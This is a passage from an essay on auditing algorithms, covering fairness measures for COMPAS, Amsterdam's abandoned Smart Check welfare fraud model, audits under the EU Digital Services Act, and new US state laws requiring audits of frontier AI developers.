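Auditors could also report the results under every norm with serious support, rather than choosing one norm. Auditees would then have much less opportunity to shop for a favorable one, and readers could apply whichever norm they held. Mayson discusses at least seven ways to compare a tool's results between groups in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law article on risk assessment and race. The table applies seven such measures to COMPAS, using ProPublica's figures.

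| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 64% | 67% |
| Mistaken flags for each missed reoffender | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| How often the tool ranks two defendants' risks correctly | 62.3% | 62.5% |

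If a gap of five percentage points is tolerated, COMPAS passes on predictive value, correct predictions and ranking, and fails on the other four measures. A table like this would have spared the public some confusion, since each side could have pointed to its row and explained why it mattered. An auditor who has the data can produce the table with little work, because six of the seven rows come from the same four counts for each group.

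ProPublica had already published results under both of the main norms. Its methodology page gives the predictive values beside the false positive rates, and even *Machine Bias* says that the tool made mistakes at roughly the same rate for both races. But the headline and Northpointe's defence each used only one norm. Full results help careful readers, but most people will hear only the verdict that somebody else draws from them.

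A court also cannot require a tool to pass on every row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, every tool and every judge will fail some reasonable test. The practical question is often whether defendants would be better off without the tool, and the table does not include the judges' own decisions. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. Greater accuracy would not show that the tools distribute their mistakes more fairly, but a court that rejects COMPAS for its false positive rates should find out what the judges' rates are.

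Numbers also cover only part of what people mean by fairness. Jacobs and Wallach mention a philosopher's account of four understandings of equal opportunity, of which ratios like these might capture one or two at most. No row in the table records a defendant's objection to being judged by the behaviour of relatives. Binns adds that people should ask why the base rates differ, since past injustice may be part of the reason. An auditor can describe such objections beside the table, but somebody must still decide which ones to include.

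Reporting several norms is still the most practical of these replies for a technical audit. It lets readers choose a norm and see what that choice implies. It suits a legislator or researcher better than a judge, who has to act on one norm when deciding a defendant's case.

### Auditing the choice of norm

The last possibility is to audit the choice of norm itself. A second auditor could check whether the auditee considered alternatives, consulted the people affected, fixed the norm before seeing the results and kept the decision away from anyone who would benefit if the system passed. Such an audit of COMPAS could have shown whether Northpointe chose predictive value before or after it knew how the tool performed on other measures.

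The second auditor also needs a norm for what counts as a good choice, and somebody could demand a third audit to check that norm. The audits can stop once people agree on the norm. For example, people who disagree deeply about false positive rates may readily agree that a company should not pick its test after seeing the answers. But if people also disagree about the procedure, such as whether convicted offenders should have a say, another audit would not resolve the matter.

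Medicine has institutions that do something similar. Doctors disagree about what respect for a patient requires, and Mittelstadt describes how ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies work through difficult cases, punish misconduct and revise their rules over time. Doctors also share a goal, the patient's health, and have legal duties to the patient. AI developers have no equivalent profession, and they owe duties mainly to their employers and shareholders. A second auditor would have few precedents to apply and might check only that the auditee had filed a document explaining its choice.

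A well-run audit of this kind could expose a company that had tried seven measures and published only the one it passed. It could not have decided between Northpointe and ProPublica if both had chosen their norms in good faith, because careful people following a sound procedure can arrive at either norm.

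## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city chose a measure of fairness, explained the choice, tested the model against it and consulted people on welfare, much as scholars had recommended after disputes like the one over COMPAS. The corrected model did well in development but badly in live use, and the city abandoned it.

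Most of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which the Pulitzer Center also published as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The reporters requested the code and documents in early 2023, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for officials to run on the real data, and the officials sent back totals for each group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could in theory have supplied false numbers, though the reporters saw no sign of this. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, which was a bigger problem.

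### What the model did

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may have to wait longer for their money during an investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong more than half the time. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

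The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that staff would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since residents must repay any benefits they were overpaid.

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. If the score was above 0.56, an employee went through a checklist and decided whether to pass the application to an investigator. A different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

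### The safeguards

The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

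In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) adds details from the city's own evaluation. The application form described the model and let people opt out, but nobody did. Dutch case law requires public bodies to be able to explain an extra check, but it is unclear whether the city told people why the model had flagged them. Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University and vice-chair of the commission that approved the project, is critical of parts of it.

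### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city's norm was an equal "false positive share" for every group:

false positive share = wrongly flagged applicants / all applicants in the group

ProPublica calculated its false positive rate for COMPAS with the same numerator, but divided it by only the people who had done nothing wrong. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check.

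| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (the city's norm) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It considered equalising the share of each group's flags that were wrong, which is Northpointe's norm in another form, but thought this measure had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups. In the first model, a larger share of flags were wrong for Dutch applicants than for other applicants.

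The city's norm can also be met while innocent applicants in one group are more likely to be flagged than those in another. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

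### The first model and its correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model's data had not prevented the bias.

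The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite bias, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators found a problem in 40 of 100 past cases involving Western nationals and in 60 of 100 involving non-Western nationals. A model trained on these cases may learn to associate anything typical of non-Western applicants with risk. The developers can give each case with a problem a weight of 1.25 if the applicant was Western and 0.83 if the applicant was non-Western, and swap these weights for cases without a problem. Each group then counts as having 50 cases with a problem and 50 without, which removes the association between nationality and risk from the data.

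After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The developers did not try to correct any other bias, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents, whose rate was already higher, and other applicants. It also found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

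Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about side effects of this kind. He wrote that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Earlier, in 2020, a study in the city had concluded that formulas for making an algorithm fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* by the Dutch statistics office, CBS.

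The city published its conclusions about the model before the pilot had tested them. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a member of staff. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes both claims.

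### The live pilot

In the pilot, which ran in the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, although the two figures may not cover quite the same population. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the pilot led to more.

The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The reporters found that applicants with children were also wrongly flagged more often. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not compare applicants with and without children.

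Accounts differ on whether the model was better than caseworkers at picking the right applications. The city concluded that it was, as Çapkurt reports, while Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of a flag being right had barely changed. Both may be describing the same small improvement. A direct comparison would have helped, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare their judgements. (The Pulitzer Center version of the story says instead that a human reviewed each application alongside the model.)

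Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

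### Why the tests did not predict the results

The model flagged so many applicants because the developers had trained it on people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases had warranted investigation, but the share was much lower among ordinary applicants. A cut-off suited to the first group will flag too many people in the second. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the cut-off.

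Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The labels may have contributed, because deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective, as the city admitted. If the staff who checked the pilot's flags were stricter or more lenient than the investigators whose decisions had trained the model, the same application could count as a correct flag in one dataset and a mistake in the other.

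Chance may also have contributed to the difference between women and men. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes identically. The pilot was large enough to show that the model flagged too many people, but perhaps too small to measure its bias against women precisely.

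The city had tested its model on recent applications that investigators had checked by hand, which is more thorough than the testing most of New York's employers do, but the results did not carry over to the next year's applicants. An audit before launch can catch a bad model, as the first round of tests did, but a good result only predicts how the model will perform in use. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, published in 2026, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. That is a strong argument for monitoring every system after launch, although it also means that some people will suffer discrimination before anyone finds it.

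### The Participation Council's objection

City staff first presented Smart Check in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The developers responded to the council's comments by reducing the number of characteristics and dropping age, but council members still opposed the project after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was "disproportionate".

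The council sent this letter two months before the city's analysts found bias in the first model. One member, Anke van der Vliet, later said that fear of discrimination was one of the council's reasons for opposing the pilot. But the argument about proportion would apply even to a model that made equal mistakes in every group. If 3% of the pilot's 1,582 applications were fraudulent, about 47 people committed fraud. Even if Smart Check had caught them all, about 360 of its 408 flags would have fallen on people who had not.

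The council was asking whether so few cases of fraud justified profiling every applicant. The city had a reasonable answer to part of this. Smart Check screened for incorrect applications, not just fraudulent ones, and an honest mistake can leave someone in debt to the city. The model's register entry also listed proportionality as an advantage, because better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations. But here the city was comparing Smart Check with its caseworkers, so better predictions would have strengthened its case without settling whether profiling every applicant was justified.

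De Koning's reply was more dismissive. He doubted that the whole council would have supported the idea, saying that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members were very scared of another scandal. He was probably right that they would not have changed their minds. But people who live on welfare have good reason to care how the city investigates them, and their strong feelings do not weaken the argument about proportion.

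The city went ahead with the pilot. A later article by Goelzer (2024) in *Slimme Check* credits the council with "valuable input", as do the city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (Openresearch.amsterdam). The guidelines present the project as an example of citizen participation and do not mention that the council asked the city to stop. A reader could easily conclude that the council supported the project and helped improve it.

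The council could influence which characteristics the model used but not whether the city built it. Elected politicians had little say either, because the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, felt that officials were informing its members rather than asking them to vote. She thought the city had never settled political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as what kind of profiling was justified.

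Even if officials and welfare recipients had agreed that wrongful investigations should fall equally on every group, they could still have disagreed about whether to profile applicants for fraud. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This algorithm might use similar data and make as many mistakes, but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation. Some of Smart Check's opponents would probably have welcomed such an algorithm.

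### Whether stopping was a success

There is a good case that ending Smart Check was a success for auditing. The city measured what happened to real applicants, found bias and stopped within months, before the model could affect many more people. New York's employers, by contrast, may keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit finds. Amsterdam also let outsiders check its work, and they confirmed the main results and found a bias that the city had missed. Amsterdam may have been the first government to run journalists' tests on data it could not legally share, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

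Monitoring during the pilot deserves most of the credit. The earlier assessments and outside reviews had supported going ahead. The Participation Council, which had no technical role, gave better advice than the experts who approved the project. Its members were right that the city risked building another discriminatory system, though they did not predict which groups the model would wrongly flag.

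The decision to stop also depended on more than the audit. Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city's fairness measure did not specify an acceptable level. De Koning's team thought the results justified further testing, but the alderman, who would have had to defend the model in public, saw them as a reason to stop.

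The welfare process remained unfair after the city stopped using the model, because it went back to caseworkers whose mistakes, by its own analysis, had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always said so. In an October 2020 letter, the municipality had already reported to the city council on preventing bias in the handling of applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

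The audit of the caseworkers could have been the project's most useful result, because it examined a process the city was going to keep. But according to Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias, whereas the developers had at least tried to correct the model's. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

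## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and other risks. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The DSA also requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Since the first audits appeared in 2024, the platforms themselves have done most of the work of turning this requirement into something an auditor can check.

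### What Article 37 requires

The duty to be audited applies to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

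The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" usually means that the platform complied but should improve something. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, which is harsh on platforms with many duties. If a platform had a 95% chance of avoiding a negative opinion on each of 75 duties, and the results were independent, it would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion.

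Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond, and three months to publish the audit, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures. A negative opinion does not itself carry a penalty, but the Commission can open an investigation and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

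### How the law reaches AI

The DSA regulates services, but many of its duties concern the AI they use. Platforms must explain in plain language which factors drive their recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. Platforms that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of the software's accuracy, and the largest must break these down by language. The risk assessments must cover the effects of both recommender and moderation systems.

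On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They say the function will now need independent audits, though many questions about the designation remain open until the Commission starts supervision.

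### A searchable archive and a systemic risk

Article 39 sets one of the law's more precise duties. Each of the largest platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, recording who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Users must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, and researchers must be able to query it with their own programs. An auditor can test much of this by placing an advertisement and looking for it in the archive.

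Articles 34 and 35 are far broader. They require a platform to identify and assess the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor cannot tell from evidence alone whether a video platform has done enough to protect elections. The auditor must first decide what counts as enough, and people who care about both free speech and honest elections disagree about that.

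The table shows the audit opinions published in 2025 on four duties, as reported in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG, an accounting firm, audits some of the platforms itself.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an advertising archive, 39(1) | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Assess systemic risks, 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
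| Reduce systemic risks, 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment, 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

Auditors gave a plain positive opinion far more often on whether a platform had kept its risk documents than on whether it had assessed the risks properly. But they seldom gave a negative opinion on broad duties such as risk assessment. They usually gave "positive with comments", which lets an auditor express doubts without finding a breach.

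### How auditors turned the broad duty into tests

EY's audit of YouTube shows the usual method. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY inspected the scales YouTube had used to score the probability and severity of each risk, and YouTube's reasons for the scores. EY does not appear to have estimated the risks itself. Suppose YouTube had rated it unlikely that its recommendations would lead teenagers to videos about extreme dieting. EY could have confirmed that staff used the scale correctly and wrote down their reasons, without finding out how often the software recommended such videos. To find out, an auditor could have set up accounts posing as teenagers and counted how often the videos were recommended.

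EY examined some of YouTube's code and checked that the main factors in the recommender system matched the public description. But in its report, EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, reasoning that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag and says such suspicions are a reason to investigate. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

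Other auditors also turned the duty into procedures. A platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the auditors of Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. The auditors would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact to say that a particular feature should have been assessed.

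FTI Consulting, a smaller firm, went further in its audit of X, formerly Twitter, which it carried out between March and August 2024 (FTI Consulting, 2024). As Albert recounts, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created a risk. FTI gave X negative opinions on parts of Articles 34 and 35.

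FTI's audit of X did not measure whether the service harmed anyone. It showed that an auditor can examine the reasoning in a risk assessment, as well as the paperwork, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. FTI also made some vague wording measurable. For example, it used standard readability tests to check whether X's terms and conditions were in clear and plain language, as the DSA requires.

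EY avoided such interpretations in its audit of Facebook. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY copied the text of each duty as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms where they existed. For instance, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours when handling certain complaints. If auditors accept whatever limit a platform sets, a platform that takes 71 hours can pass because it promised 72, while one that takes 30 may fail because it promised 24, even though it serves its users better. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* confirms that platforms interpreted terms differently and that some of their benchmarks varied widely.

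This is close to ethics shopping, except that the company is choosing how to interpret a law. Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, not with the platform's interpretation of it. He accepts that auditors who interpreted the law would sometimes disagree, but thinks that competing interpretations could help clarify what it requires. The accountants' reluctance is understandable, since EY has no democratic mandate to decide how much risk to an election is tolerable. But Meta has no such mandate either, and it has more to gain from a lenient interpretation.

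The Commission can reduce the problem by saying what it expects. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children, and most companies now compare their procedures with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). A platform can still describe a risk in a way that suits it. In its latest assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes it cheaper to fake sexual images of real people, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere. The Commission, by contrast, is investigating images made by X's own chatbot, Grok.

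### Where auditors gave no opinion

Auditors often declined to judge whether platforms had met duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's, including the advertising archive. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen.

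Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows for gaps by requiring an auditor who cannot reach an opinion to explain why. But Holznagel points out that nothing in the article exempts duties under investigation. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An investigation leaves a platform's evidence in place, so an auditor could still have given an opinion on the evidence it had. FTI did so for X while the Commission was investigating the same duties.

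Albert suspects the auditors' real concern was liability. If an auditor passes a platform and the Commission then fines it, the auditor looks careless and may face a lawsuit. If the auditor fails the platform, it annoys its client and gives the Commission material to use against that client. Giving no opinion is safest for the auditor, but it leaves the public without an independent check on the duties that are most in doubt. That check could be missing for years, because investigations and appeals can last that long.

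### The opinions so far

The table combines KPMG's later figures with those in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025).

| | Published late 2024 | Published late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
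| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Compliance appears to have improved based on the percentages for individual duties, but these leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X's negative opinions on systemic risk therefore disappeared from the figures in 2025, when a new auditor declined to judge those duties. The second round also added four newly designated platforms.

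Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. In 2025 the fully positive report went to Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions, after being the only service with none the year before. Wikipedia is unlikely to have become the least compliant large website in Europe. The results were this extreme partly because the auditors of these two services gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted it once for every duty within that article. Auditors also use "negative" in different ways. The Google Play report published by Google (2025) has separate categories for partial compliance and for faults that the company had already fixed, and both count as negative opinions.

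Auditors were more willing to fail platforms on precise duties. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors can check this by sampling reports and seeing whether the replies went out. In 2025, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15% the year before.

Platforms are publishing a third round of reports, but some had not published theirs by 1 December 2026, and there are no complete counts.

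### What auditors said before the fines

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches the Commission found: X's blue check marks misled users about whose accounts were genuine, its advertising archive was unreliable and lacked transparency, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

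About a week earlier, X had published its second audit, by the accounting firm BDO. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covered 75 duties, and BDO gave a positive opinion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. Another 14 had not arisen during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It gave no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. They included every duty over which the Commission then fined X. BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the gaps, but added that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

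The advertising archive is the most telling gap, because BDO could have searched it and reported the results, whatever evidence the Commission held. X also cited the independent audit's conclusions on the archive in its defence. The European Commission (2026) addressed that claim in a section of its decision and still found a breach.

In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks of unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Because of the investigation, KPMG, its first auditor, had given no opinion on how it handled systemic risks. A few months before the AliExpress fine, the Commission had fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million for similar breaches. Temu had not published any audit report by December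 2025, even though the Commission had designated it in May 2024.

The auditors neither contradicted the Commission in these cases nor helped it in public. The clearest opinion against a platform on systemic risk was FTI's on X, and a year later the Commission had still not decided whether FTI was right. The Commission's enforcement record is nevertheless stronger than New York's record on hiring software.

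### Auditors who depend on their clients

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing, among other reasons, the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group that could be expected to withhold an opinion on the same duties. Albert asks whether the system already suffers from "audit capture".

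Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of capture in *Taming the few* (2021), when the DSA was still a draft. A regulator or auditor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the companies it is supposed to check. The paper argues that the law gives auditors a public task but leaves them economically dependent on a few very powerful companies. This dependence can influence audits even without bribery. The market has only about two dozen clients, and each can see how the others' auditors behave. An auditing firm known for strict readings of the law may get no clients, and the law is vague enough that a lenient reading is easy to justify.

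Accounting firms have another reason to keep these clients happy, because they may want to sell them tax advice or consulting. For this reason, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked the EU to separate auditing from consulting. The final law separates them only partly, through 12-month limits on related services. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and Tech Policy Press noted that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms.

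However, the audit results do not suggest that auditors simply favour the platforms that pay them. Auditors gave 16 of the first 19 clients an overall negative opinion, and only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round. Pornhub kept FTI, which has failed it on protecting children two years in a row. Pornhub refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub did not change its policy.

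Fear of lawsuits could also explain the accountants' caution about duties under investigation, but not why X chose an auditor likely to be this cautious. The evidence fits a narrower version of the capture argument, in which paid auditors will report a missed deadline but avoid judging whether a client's main product is dangerous. Payment probably influences auditors' judgments most where the law is vaguest.

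### The case for the audits

Before the DSA, outsiders had few ways to learn how a platform applied its own rules. The first audits came to almost 3,000 pages and include some useful details. EY's report disclosed that Facebook treats a user as a frequent poster of illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the account in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Because the auditor published the threshold, he and legislators can now challenge it.

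The audits may also have led platforms to correct faults. Between the first two rounds, the share of audit opinions that were negative fell from about 26% to 5% for manipulative design, such as buttons that steer users towards a choice. For recommender systems, it fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty, to zero. The recommender duties concern explanations and choices for users, so this result does not show that the recommendations are safe. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but campaigners complained that the setting did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem in its first audit.

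The European Commission calls audits "an important tool" of supervision in its detailed rules for auditors, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Those rules already require auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures against systemic risk are effective. Without changing the DSA, the Commission could insist on this analysis and stop auditors from skipping duties under investigation. Getting auditors to agree on what "effective" means would be harder, and ChatGPT's first auditor will have to apply the word to a chatbot with no earlier audit to copy.

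## American state laws on audits of frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. In September California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license them. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so for now the laws can be judged only by their texts.

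| Law | What it does | Norm for the audit | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers | A list of legal duties, including the duty to follow a safety framework that the developer writes | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate expert auditors, whom developers may hire | Metrics and methods that the auditor proposes | 1 January 2028 |
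| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors who check compliance with state law register | State law, checked by industry standards where suitable ones exist | 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing | None yet | Possible bill in early 2027 |

### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois bill had little opposition. The state Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the bill closely follows earlier laws in California and New York, which also impose safety and transparency duties on large developers. The main addition is a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

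The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training of the same model, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't require auditors to check whether a chatbot gives biased hiring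 advice or encourages self-harm. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for frontier audits appeared six months before the law, wanted auditors to cover such everyday failures and social harms too.

### A norm that the developer writes

From 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is audited against, as AstraZeneca did, but here the law requires the audit and the state can fine a company that breaks its promises.

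A loose promise is easier to keep than a strict one, as with the deadlines that platforms set themselves under the Digital Services Act. Suppose two developers test their models with the same 100 questions about making dangerous viruses. Developer A has promised not to release any model that answers more than 20 correctly. Developer B has promised to take "appropriate precautions" if a model shows "significant" biological capabilities. A's new model answers 22 correctly, so A breaks its promise by releasing it, even with a filter that blocks requests about viruses. B's new model answers 60 correctly, but B can release it with the same filter and still claim to have kept its promise.

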